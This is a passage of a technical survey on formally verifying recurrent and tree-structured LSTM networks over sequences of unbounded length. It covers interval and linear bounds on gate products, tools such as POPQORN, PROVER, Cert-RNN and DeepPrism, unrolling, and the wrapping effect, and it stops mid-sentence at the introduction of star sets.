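# Formal verification of recurrent and tree-structured neural networks over unbounded input lengths

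## What is being verified, and what "unbounded length" means

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs someone thought to try, so it can miss the ones an attacker would look for. Most of the research concerns feed-forward networks, which take one input of fixed size and compute one output. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Tree-structured networks do something similar along the branches of a tree, for example by combining the words of a sentence into phrases and the phrases into the whole sentence. Both kinds of network use one fixed set of weights for inputs of any length, so a proof that covers all inputs cannot rely on there being a longest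 one.

Speech, text, sensor readings and a robot's observations all arrive as sequences of varying length. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, used speaker recognition as their test case because recordings differ in length and mistaking one speaker for another is a security problem. Controllers with memory are also difficult to verify because the same observation can lead to different actions, depending on what came before it. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a verifier must work out which hidden states the agent can be in, because bounding the change in the input is not enough.

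Transformers replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but recurrence has returned in state space models such as Mamba. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) write the core of such a model as $h_t = \mathit{gate}(x_t)\cdot h_{t-1} + \mathit{inc}(x_t)$. The current input determines a matrix, which multiplies the previous state, and a vector, which is added to the product. Alsmann and Lange describe the formal verification of these models as largely unexplored.

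### The networks

A recurrent network applies one update rule $F$ over and over:

$$h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th item of the sequence (for text, a vector that represents a word), $h_t$ is the hidden state after that item, and $h_0$ is usually all zeros. A classifier computes its answer from the last state, while a controller computes an action from every state. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) treats the network as an automaton with infinitely many states, in which each input changes the state from one vector to another.

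The toy network of Jacoby and colleagues has a single number as its state:

$$h_t = \max(0,\; h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn. The function $\max(0,z)$ is called ReLU.

Practical recurrent networks have a more elaborate $F$. Simple update rules train badly on long sequences, because the training signal shrinks or grows exponentially on its way back through the steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, deals with this by adding a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give the update as six equations:

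$$i_t = \sigma(W^{(i)}x_t + U^{(i)}h_{t-1} + b^{(i)})$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W^{(f)}x_t + U^{(f)}h_{t-1} + b^{(f)})$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W^{(o)}x_t + U^{(o)}h_{t-1} + b^{(o)})$$
$$u_t = \tanh(W^{(u)}x_t + U^{(u)}h_{t-1} + b^{(u)})$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the trained weights. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f_t$ scales down the old cell, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new candidate content $u_t$, and the new cell is the sum of these two scaled vectors. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into $h_t$.

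For verification, an LSTM's hidden state is the pair $(h_t, c_t)$, because the next step needs both. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) concatenate the two and call the result the state.

A Tree-LSTM replaces the single predecessor with several children. In the binary version of Tai and colleagues, which follows a sentence's grammatical parse tree, word vectors enter only at the leaves. An internal node merges the states $(h_L, c_L)$ and $(h_R, c_R)$ of its left and right child:

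$$i = \sigma(U^{(i)}_L h_L + U^{(i)}_R h_R + b^{(i)})$$
$$f_L = \sigma(U^{(f)}_{LL} h_L + U^{(f)}_{LR} h_R + b^{(f)})$$
$$f_R = \sigma(U^{(f)}_{RL} h_L + U^{(f)}_{RR} h_R + b^{(f)})$$
$$o = \sigma(U^{(o)}_L h_L + U^{(o)}_R h_R + b^{(o)})$$
$$u = \tanh(U^{(u)}_L h_L + U^{(u)}_R h_R + b^{(u)})$$
$$c = i \odot u + f_L \odot c_L + f_R \odot c_R$$
$$h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

Each child has its own forget gate, so a trained node can keep most of a verb phrase on the right and little of the noun phrase on the left. Both forget gates depend on both children. Zhu, Sobhani and Guo (2015) independently developed nearly the same node in *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures*. Their input and forget gates also take the children's cells $c_L$ and $c_R$ as inputs, and their output gate also takes the new cell.

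### Specifications, soundness and over-approximation

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. Nobody can write down in mathematics which pictures show a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verification therefore deals with narrower properties that people can state exactly. The usual one is robustness: small changes to an input must leave the prediction as it was. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a perturbation space $S(x)$ that contains $x$ and all the altered versions of it that should get the same label, a network $N$ is robust at $x$ if

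$$N(z) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in S(x)$$

A proof of such a statement is called a certificate. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the statement holds. For example, an LSTM that Zhang and colleagues trained in the normal way rated "this is pretty dicey material" as negative, but rated it as positive after they replaced "is" with "becomes" and duplicated the word "pretty" and the full stop.

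A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Achieving both is computationally hard even without recurrence. For a feed-forward ReLU network and simple linear conditions, deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

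Most methods for recurrent networks are sound but incomplete. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state or output the network can reach and possibly others. If everything in this set meets the requirement, so does every state or output the network can reach.

The toy neuron shows both sides of this. Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and the output, which equals the state, must stay below 16 for five steps. Each step adds at most 3, so the state lies in $[0, 3t]$ after $t$ steps and never exceeds 15 during the five steps. A verifier could use a single box for all five steps, where a box is a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. With one neuron, the box is the interval $[0, 15]$, which proves the property because every value in it is below 16.

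A second requirement is that the output is at most 6 after two inputs. The network also meets this one, but the verifier ends without a verdict because the box contains 10 and does not depend on the number of inputs read. The interval $[0, 3t]$, a tighter over-approximation that keeps the dependence on $t$, is enough to prove both properties.

So a failed proof does not show that the property is false. In Jacoby and colleagues' main experiment, 931 of 2,850 robustness queries ended without a proof, and the researchers could not tell whether those networks were vulnerable or the bounds were too loose.

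Complete methods exist for sequences of limited length. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) gives a sound and complete procedure for controllers built from ReLU recurrent networks, over a bounded number of steps. The procedure unrolls the network, copying it once per time step to obtain an ordinary feed-forward network. But the LSTM's sigmoid and tanh are not piecewise linear as ReLU is, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps.

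*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) makes the same distinction between exact methods, which are precise but scale poorly, and approximate methods, which scale better but lose accuracy. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) includes both in one framework. Its exact description of the reachable states grows with every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, and more of these accumulate at each step. The paper therefore adds a version that limits the size of the description but over-approximates the reachable states.

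### Why not try every input

For text, the perturbation space is often finite, so enumeration would be both sound and complete, but it is infeasible. If each word in a 20-word sentence has two synonyms, there are three choices per position and $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, variants. A machine that classified a million sentences a second would need 58 minutes to check them all. A 40-word sentence would have about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ variants, and the same machine would need about 385,000 years.

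Limiting the number of edits can still leave a very large number of sentences to check. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to $\delta$ duplicated words and up to $\delta$ synonym substitutions, and checked the variants exhaustively only for $\delta$ up to 3. At $\delta = 5$, the sentence with the most variants in their test set had about $10^{10}$.

Audio and sensor inputs cannot be enumerated. Jacoby and colleagues let each of 40 input numbers shift by up to 0.01 at every time step, which gives infinitely many possible inputs even for a sequence of one time step.

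### Three claims that all pass as "any length"

Papers in this area often advertise freedom from a length limit, and they mean quite different things by it.

The most modest claim, made by Zhang and colleagues, is a per-input certificate. Their method accepts an input of any length, and each run certifies that input together with its edited versions, some of which may be longer or shorter. The edits include deleting a stop word, such as "the" or "to", and duplicating a word. If the user allows two of each, the certificate for a 20-word sentence can cover variants of 18 to 22 words. For a given set of edit rules, the number of LSTM updates the method has to bound grows only linearly with sentence length, so it remains practical for long inputs. Still, each certificate covers a finite range of lengths, and each new sentence needs its own certificate.

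A long-horizon proof, by contrast, covers a sequence up to a maximum number of steps, $T_{\max}$, chosen by the user, and the computation it needs hardly depends on how large $T_{\max}$ is. Jacoby and colleagues offer this kind of proof. Unrolling a network with $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)\cdot n$ neurons, while their construction adds one, an extra input that represents the time step, and bounds the memory by a function of it. On a small network with $T_{\max} = 180$, their tool finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool they compared it with reached the 24-hour limit without finishing.

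Although the tool is fast, its bounds loosen as $t$ grows while the real values mostly stay about the same, so it generally proved fewer properties at larger $T_{\max}$. A proof for one horizon also does not extend to the next. For example, the toy neuron stays below 16 for five steps, but a sixth input of 3 can bring it to 18.

The strongest claim is an all-time proof, which shows that the property holds at every time step, with no limit on the number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, gave the first sound algorithm for such proofs about a recurrent controller acting in an environment. The property has the form "the system always stays inside region $C$". The proof needs an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the start state and that no update can leave. If the toy neuron receives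 only inputs between −3 and 0, the set $\{0\}$ is an inductive invariant, because the state starts at 0 and every update keeps it there.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended this work to several agents and to richer properties, such as reaching a target and then remaining there. Their formulation allows LSTMs and state space models, although the recurrent controllers in their experiments are plain recurrent networks. They also prove that the unbounded problem is undecidable in general, so any sound method will fail to prove some true properties over unbounded time.

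An all-time proof implies the corresponding long-horizon proof for every $T_{\max}$. It does not replace a per-input certificate, which covers one sentence and its near neighbours rather than a system's long-run behaviour. The main families of methods divide as follows.

| Family of methods | Lengths that one proof covers | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling into a feed-forward network | Up to a named maximum, at steeply rising cost | None of the three |
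| Carrying bounds through the sequence step by step | The length of the given input | Per-input certificate, without changes of length |
| Sharing work among edited sentences or trees, as in Zhang and colleagues | The given input's length, plus or minus the permitted edits | Per-input certificate |
| Invariants that depend on the time step, as in Jacoby and colleagues | Up to a named maximum, at nearly constant cost | Long-horizon proof |
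| Invariants without a time limit, as in Hosseini and Lomuscio | Every time step | All-time proof |

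## Bounding a single LSTM update

The toy neuron adds each input to its state, and sums are easy to bound with intervals. An LSTM update also multiplies at each of its three gates, and products are harder to bound. A proof about a whole sequence must bound this update at every item, so any slack in the bounds recurs at every step.

### One update in boxes

Interval arithmetic computes the update on intervals instead of single numbers. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper end of every variable with a positive weight and the lower end of every variable with a negative weight. The lower bound does the reverse. Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so applying them to the two ends of an interval gives their exact range over it. To multiply $[a,b]$ by $[c,d]$, a verifier computes $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ and keeps the smallest and the largest. To add two intervals, it adds the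 lower ends and the upper ends.

Take an LSTM with a single unit and the following gates, where $x$ is the new input and $(h, c)$ is the old state:

$$i=\sigma(x-h),\quad f=\sigma(1-x+2h),\quad o=\sigma(x+h),\quad u=\tanh(2x-h-1)$$

Suppose $x$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$, $h$ in $[0.2, 0.4]$ and $c$ in $[0.5, 0.7]$. The table shows the boxes at each step of the update, with lower ends rounded down and upper ends rounded up so that every box remains an over-approximation.

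| Quantity | Box before sigmoid or tanh | Resulting box |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate $i$ | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.622, 0.711] |
| Forget gate $f$ | [0.3, 0.9] | [0.574, 0.711] |
| Output gate $o$ | [1.1, 1.5] | [0.750, 0.818] |
| Candidate $u$ | [0.4, 1.0] | [0.379, 0.762] |
| $f \cdot c$ | | [0.287, 0.498] |
| $i \cdot u$ | | [0.236, 0.542] |
| New cell $c' = f c + i u$ | | [0.523, 1.040] |
| $\tanh(c')$ | [0.523, 1.040] | [0.480, 0.778] |
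| New output $h' = o \tanh(c')$ | | [0.360, 0.636] |

These boxes are sound but wide. Over all permitted values of $x$, $h$ and $c$, the new cell state actually ranges from 0.592 to 0.944 and the new output from 0.418 to 0.590. After one update of one unit, the boxes are about 47% and 60% wider than these ranges, respectively.

The excess comes from combining values that cannot occur together. The new cell reaches 1.040 only if the forget gate is at 0.711, which requires $x = 0.9$ and $h = 0.4$. The input gate and the candidate must also be at their largest, which requires $x = 1.1$ and $h = 0.2$.

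### Lost correlation

The same loss occurs in a gated average $z\cdot a + (1-z)\cdot b$, the kind of state update used by the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and the gate $z$ lies in $[0.2, 0.8]$. The true result is 1 for every $z$, but interval arithmetic gives $[0.2, 0.8]$ for each term and $[0.4, 1.6]$ for their sum. Reaching 1.6 would require $z$ to be 0.8 in the first term and 0.2 in the second.

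Interval arithmetic on these operations is exact when every variable occurs only once. The average in this example can be rewritten as $b + z\cdot(a-b)$, where $z$ occurs only once, and interval arithmetic then gives exactly 1. An LSTM update cannot be rewritten this way because $x$ and $h$ occur in all four gates.

The more general remedy is to write each bound as a linear expression in earlier quantities and substitute numbers only at the end. In the gated average, the two terms become $z$ and $1-z$, which sum to 1 whatever the value of $z$.

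The practical effect depends on the network, but one experiment isolates it. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a tool named PROVER to verify classifiers of spoken digits. Before the LSTM receives a recording, the system squares some values and takes logarithms of others. The researchers bounded these two operations with linear expressions, then repeated the run using plain intervals for them and changing nothing else. The share of recordings proved robust fell from 86% to 61% at a perturbation of −90 decibels relative to the recording, and from 70% to 20% at −80 decibels, which is louder.

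### Planes around a product

A linear expression in two variables is a plane, so bounding a product linearly means placing one plane above its surface and one below. For a plain product $ab$ there is a simple pair. Write $\bar a, \bar b$ for the midpoints of the two intervals and $w_a, w_b$ for their widths. Then

$$\bar b\,a + \bar a\,b - \bar a\bar b - \tfrac14 w_a w_b \;\le\; ab \;\le\; \bar b\,a + \bar a\,b - \bar a\bar b + \tfrac14 w_a w_b$$

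For $i\cdot u$ in the worked example, these planes are 0.017 apart, while the box for the same product is 0.306 wide. The product can still vary over its whole range, but for any given $i$ and $u$ the planes confine it to a narrow interval.

Sigmoid and tanh need straight lines of their own. In this example all their inputs are positive and both curves bend downwards, so a tangent lies above each curve and a chord lies below. Taking tangents at the midpoints, putting them into the planes and collecting terms gives

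$$c' \;\le\; 0.8356\,x - 0.2752\,h + 0.6427\,c - 0.3323$$

The largest value of the right-hand side over the permitted inputs is 0.982. The same steps with the lower planes give a lower bound of 0.575. The interval $[0.575, 0.982]$ has about two thirds less excess width than the box. It is tighter because $x$ enters through the forget gate with a coefficient of −0.137 and through the input gate and candidate with +0.973, and these terms partly cancel in the linear expression.

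In 2021, Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, used product planes like these in a quick version of their tool. It bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and the product separately, and each of the three adds its own error. The alternative is to treat the whole combination as one surface and enclose it directly. If $v$ and $w$ are the values before sigmoid and tanh, the task is to find six coefficients such that

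$$A_l v + B_l w + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(w) \;\le\; A_u v + B_u w + C_u$$

for every $(v, w)$ in a rectangle. Each LSTM unit needs this twice per update, for the input gate times the candidate and for the output gate times the cell. It also needs planes around $\sigma(v)\,w$ for the forget gate times the old cell.

Bounding the surface $\sigma(v)\tanh(w)$ is much harder than bounding a single activation function. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are curves in two dimensions, and simple formulas give their best bounding lines. The surface rises with $v$ where $w$ is positive and falls with $v$ where $w$ is negative. As Ryou and colleagues point out, it is neither convex nor concave, and its best bounding planes have no closed-form formula. Verification tools differ mainly in how they search for good planes.

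### Searching for the planes

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu et al., 2019) was the first published method to give guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs and GRUs. For each product in each unit, it finds the coefficients of a plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent.

It then works backwards from the output. A class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. For an upper bound on the score, POPQORN replaces each product by its upper plane where the weight is positive and by its lower plane where the weight is negative. It replaces the gates' inputs by their definitions, meets the products of the previous step, and repeats. At the end only the network's inputs $x^{(k)}$ remain, with some coefficients $\tilde W^{(k)}$. If every input number may move by up to $\epsilon$ from its original value $x_0^{(k)}$, the largest possible score is

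$$\gamma^U = \sum_k \left(\tilde W^{(k)} x_0^{(k)} + \epsilon\,\lVert \tilde W^{(k)}\rVert_1\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. The prediction is safe if the lower bound on the correct class is at least the upper bound on every other class. The planes themselves depend on $\epsilon$, so POPQORN finds the largest safe $\epsilon$ by binary search.

Ko and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using LSTMs that read each image in slices. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units and four slices, the average certified $\epsilon$ was 0.0202. An attack adapted to the same networks needed an average $\epsilon$ of 0.2546 to change the prediction. The smallest change that alters a prediction lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of more than twelve. An estimate without a guarantee gave 0.0765, which suggests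 that loose bounds account for a good part of the gap. The computation was slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 images on a server with 16 graphics processors.

One source of slack is the final comparison of class scores. The lower bound on one score and the upper bound on another may come from different inputs, so the comparison again ignores the correlation between the scores. PROVER avoids this by bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

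PROVER also replaces the slow search. Ryou and colleagues define the best lower plane as the one that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface, over the rectangle $R$:

$$\min_{A,B,C} \int_{R} \big(\sigma(v)\tanh(w) - (Av+Bw+C)\big)\,dv\,dw \quad\text{with the plane below the surface on } R$$

They cannot solve this exactly, so they draw 100 random points from the rectangle and require the plane to stay below the surface at those points. That leaves a linear program with three unknowns, which standard software solves quickly.

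The resulting plane may cut through the surface between two sample points, which would make the method unsound. PROVER therefore computes the smallest value of surface minus plane over the whole rectangle and shifts the plane by that amount. A smooth function on a rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner or at a point where the relevant derivatives vanish, so only a few candidates need checking. Those on the edges come from quadratic equations. For those inside, write $s = \sigma(v)$ and eliminate $\tanh(w)$, which leaves

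$$s^4 - (2+B)s^3 + (1+2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0$$

The other surface, $\sigma(v)\,w$, is saddle-shaped throughout, so its minimum always lies on the boundary. Sampling therefore affects how tight the plane is but not whether it is valid, and the plane approaches the best one as the number of sampled points grows.

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER and POPQORN on ten images, using a one-layer LSTM with 32 units that read each digit in seven slices. They changed one slice at a time, and PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN in every slice. In the slowest case, with changes in the first slice, PROVER took 65 seconds per image and POPQORN took 2,160.

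### Choosing planes by their effect on the result

The proof depends on the lower bound on the final difference between class scores. A plane that fits the surface less closely may give a better bound, because its slope may cancel better against the rest of the network. In a small example from Ryou and colleagues, with a single LSTM cell and two output classes, the best-fitting planes give a lower bound of −0.11 and the proof fails, but other planes give 0.01 and it succeeds.

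To find such planes, the full version of PROVER computes five candidates for each bound. One uses sample points from the whole rectangle, and the other four use points from the triangles that its diagonals cut out. PROVER then takes a weighted average of the five, with non-negative weights that sum to one. An average of planes that lie below a surface also lies below it, so every choice of weights is sound. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights to raise the final bound, and it stops once the bound becomes positive.

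Averaging the planes helped considerably on stacked networks. For an LSTM with two layers of 32 units and four slices per digit, with every pixel allowed to change by 0.013, the verifier proved 39% of the tested digits robust with single planes and 89% with averaged planes. However, averaging increased the time per image from 65 seconds to 348 in the seven-slice comparison with POPQORN.

This was enough to certify LSTM speech classifiers for the first time. On a network with two layers of 50 units that recognises 35 spoken words, PROVER proved 75% of the tested recordings robust at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. It also handled a motion-sensor classifier with four layers of 256 units.

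Even with the best weights, PROVER bounds a curved surface with only one plane on each side. The gap between the planes and the surface adds error at each slice. With one layer of 32 units and an input change of 0.01, the share of digits proved robust fell from 91% at four slices to 63% at seven.

### Parallel planes and shared error terms

Cert-RNN represents the reachable states by a zonotope. Each coordinate is a centre plus multiples of error terms $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \dots$, all between −1 and 1, and the coordinates share the same terms. For example, $1 + 0.5\epsilon_1$ and $2 - 0.5\epsilon_1$ each range over an interval of width one, but their sum is always 3. Weighted sums of such expressions can be computed exactly.

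To keep the result of a product in this form, the planes above and below must be parallel. If both have slopes $A$ and $B$, and their constants are $C_1$ below and $C_2$ above, the product becomes

$$A v + B w + \frac{C_1+C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2-C_1}{2}\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$$

The new error term stands for everything the planes do not capture, and Du and colleagues aim to keep its coefficient small. They obtain the slopes from formulas, with nine cases according to the signs of $v$ and $w$ over the rectangle. When both ranges are non-negative, with $v$ in $[l_v,u_v]$ and $w$ in $[l_w,u_w]$, the slopes are

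$$A=\frac{(\sigma(u_v)-\sigma(l_v))(\tanh u_w+\tanh l_w)}{2(u_v-l_v)},\quad B=\frac{(\sigma(u_v)+\sigma(l_v))(\tanh u_w-\tanh l_w)}{2(u_w-l_w)}$$

Each is the average slope of the surface along two opposite edges of the rectangle. The method is fast because it doesn't need to train or optimise anything for each product.

The headline result, a certified change 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's, is for a plain recurrent network, which has no gate products. On LSTMs, the certified change was 2% to 29% larger. With 32 units and one time step, for example, the average certified change to a handwritten digit rose from 0.0152 to 0.0187, but with seven time steps it rose only from 0.0054 to 0.0056. Speed improved far more consistently. Average running times for those two networks fell from 47 minutes to under 3 minutes, and from about 25 hours to 1.5 hours.

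The same experiments support enclosing the combined surface directly. The quick version of Cert-RNN, which bounds sigmoid, tanh and the product separately, ran in less than a minute but certified only 0.0132 on the one-step network, less than POPQORN did.

Cert-RNN's bounds are loosest when the range of $w$ includes both positive and negative values. The surface then rises with $v$ in one part of the rectangle and falls in another. If the range of $v$ does not cross zero, the formulas set $A$ to zero, which discards the link between the product and the gate. Candidate values often lie near zero, so this case is fairly common. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the smallest new error term does not guarantee the narrowest final range. PROVER's averaging addresses this problem.

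### Penalising the tilt of a plane

In November 2025, *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* returned to PROVER's linear program and changed what it minimises. The two planes and the four vertical sides over the rectangle enclose a solid, a box with a slanted top and bottom. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre:

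$$V = (u_v-l_v)(u_w-l_w)\,\big(z_c^{(u)} - z_c^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $z_c^{(u)}$ and $z_c^{(l)}$ are the heights of the upper and lower planes at the centre. The formula is linear in the coefficients, so one linear program finds both planes.

The volume between the two planes is the volume between the upper plane and the surface plus the volume between the surface and the lower plane. PROVER already minimises these two volumes, one at a time. No constraint links the planes, so without sampling the paper's program and PROVER's would have the same solutions. The paper presents volume as a way to optimise the planes jointly, which is therefore less new than it looks. The volume formula's advantage is that the objective no longer depends on random points.

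What does change the answer is an extra term for surface area. Many pairs of planes enclose the same volume, because tilting a plane about its centre leaves the volume alone. Steeper planes have a larger area, and the paper replaces area by a simpler measure of tilt, the height differences between each plane's corners $z_j$ and its centre $z_c$. The tool, DeepPrism, minimises

$$\alpha\,\big(z_c^{(u)} - z_c^{(l)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{8} |z_j - z_c|$$

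where the sum covers the four corners of each plane. A flatter plane allows a narrower range of outputs but retains less of the correlation with $v$ and $w$. In the extreme case, two horizontal planes are just an interval. The weight $\alpha$ sets this balance, and no theory fixes it. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and settled on 0.674, which gave the best average margin between the classes.

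The effect on MNIST was large with one plane on each side. The table shows how many of 100 digits were proved robust when every pixel may change by 0.012, and the running time in seconds.

| Slices | Units per layer | Layers | PROVER, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 (1.47 s) | 83 (1.79 s) |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 (3.02 s) | 68 (3.57 s) |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 (4.56 s) | 59 (5.25 s) |
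| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 (2.84 s) | 88 (3.15 s) |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 (5.46 s) | 93 (6.18 s) |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 (2.70 s) | 53 (3.03 s) |

The gains were smaller on other datasets. On the 35-word speech task at −100 decibels, the figure rose from 44 to 46. On film reviews, with changes of 0.07 to the word embeddings, it rose from 48 to 59.

The advantage also mostly disappears once both tools average several planes. The paper describes the remaining difference as not significant, because gradient descent makes up for a weaker starting set. The new objective is therefore mainly useful when a verifier can use only one plane per side.

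The way DeepPrism divides the rectangle matters more with several planes. On a network with two layers of 32 units and a change of 0.020, it proved 20 digits out of 100 when it divided the rectangle into four triangles, as PROVER does, and 64 when it used sixteen smaller rectangles. The time rose from 22 to 38 seconds. On the one-layer version, it proved 23 with either division.

### The unused part of the rectangle

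All four tools fit their planes over a full rectangle of $v$ and $w$, although the network can usually reach only part of it. In the worked example, the input gate receives $v = x - h$ and the candidate receives $w = 2x - h - 1$. Their intervals, $[0.5, 0.9]$ and $[0.4, 1.0]$, form a rectangle with an area of 0.24. The pairs that can occur fill a slanted strip with an area of 0.04, one sixth of the rectangle.

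The planes must still bound the surface over the other five sixths of the rectangle, which widens the gap between them. Cert-RNN has a zonotope that describes the strip but explicitly widens it to a rectangle before computing the planes. PROVER's extra candidates do not help, because each must also hold over the whole rectangle.

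## Carrying bounds through a long sequence

To prove something about a whole sequence, a verifier must combine its bounds on single updates. It can unroll the network into a feed-forward one, but the problem then grows with every item. It can also compute a set of possible states after each item and start the next update from that set. The amount of computation per step can then stay constant, but the errors accumulate.

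### Unrolling

Akintunde and colleagues proved that unrolling a recurrent network into a feed-forward one preserves its output on every sequence of a given length $n$. For a ReLU network with the update $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$, the unrolled network receives all $n$ items at once. Its layer $k$ computes $h_k$ from $h_{k-1}$ and $x_k$, using the original matrices $W$ and $V$, and passes on the items that later layers need. Any verifier for feed-forward networks can therefore check the recurrent network on sequences of length $n$.

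The construction has two versions. "Input on start" multiplies every item by $V$ in the first layer and carries the products forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw items and multiplies each one when it is needed. The test controller had 16 hidden units and two inputs, so a raw item takes up two numbers and a product takes up 16.

The tool RNSVerify turns the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations to consider.

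The test controller keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right at each step. The pendulum starts between upright and 2.8 degrees to the right, possibly moving further right, and the property limits how far left it may be after $n$ steps. The program has 273 variables for one step. For eight steps, it has 4,970 with input on demand and 11,130 with input on start. These numbers grow with the cube of $n$ because the controller acts at every step, and each action needs its own unrolling, which is longer than the last and also has to carry its unused items.

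With input on start and a limit of 18 degrees, solving took 0.056 seconds for one step and 693 seconds for eight. Input on demand was faster in every test of four or more steps. The method also found a fault in the controller. When the pendulum started upright and at rest, the controller kept pushing left for three steps and let the pendulum fall past a limit of 2.6 degrees.

### How a box grows while the true set does not

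A verifier that works step by step needs a set $S_t$ with

$$S_t \supseteq \{F(x,h) : x \in X_t,\; h \in S_{t-1}\}$$

where $X_t$ contains the permitted values of the $t$-th item. If every $S_t$ is a box, each step costs the same and the total cost grows only linearly with length. However, any state that $S_{t-1}$ contains by mistake goes through the next update as if the network could reach it.

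This can ruin the bounds even when the update is linear and there is no input at all. Suppose the state has two coordinates and each update rotates it by 45 degrees:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} h_{t-1}$$

Let the start states fill the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$. One step rotates this square into a diamond of the same size, with corners on the axes at distance $\sqrt2$ from the origin. The smallest box around the diamond is $[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]\times[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$. In the second step, the verifier rotates this whole box, including the corners that lie outside the diamond, so the next box is $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$, although the true states fill the original square again. They also fill that square after 20 steps, but the box is then $(\sqrt2)^{20} = 1{,}024$ times as wide.

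Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, use the rotated square as its simplest example. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* shows through repeated rotation that the excess can grow exponentially.

For a linear update $h_t = W h_{t-1}$, the box widths follow $w_t = |W|\,w_{t-1}$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. Taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative weights, so the boxes can grow even when the states shrink. If each update also scales the rotated state by 0.9, the start state has little effect after 20 steps and the true set shrinks to about an eighth of its initial width, but the box grows to about 124 times its initial width.

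A tanh in the update would stop the box from growing past −1 and 1, but a box that reaches those limits adds no information, because the output of any tanh lies in that range.

The remedy is to track how the coordinates depend on each other. Cert-RNN's zonotopes do this with shared error terms. In that form the starting square is $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)$. One rotation gives $\big((\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)/\sqrt2,\; (\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)/\sqrt2\big)$, and a second gives $(-\epsilon_2, \epsilon_1)$, which is exactly the original square. POPQORN and PROVER get a similar benefit by substituting their linear bounds back to the network's inputs. To bound each new step, they must substitute back through all the earlier ones, so the number of substitutions grows with the square of the sequence length.

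Shared terms have drawbacks too. Rump and Kashiwagi point out that each operation takes more computation than with intervals, and that the resulting bounds are sometimes looser. If a number lies in $[1,3]$, its square lies in $[1,9]$, but the basic multiplication rule for shared terms gives $[-1,9]$. Their software therefore keeps an ordinary interval alongside each expression and uses both.

### Star sets

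Zonotopes handle rotations exactly, but they cannot describe the result of a ReLU exactly, because a ReLU treats the positive and negative parts of a set differently. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, use a more flexible description called a star:

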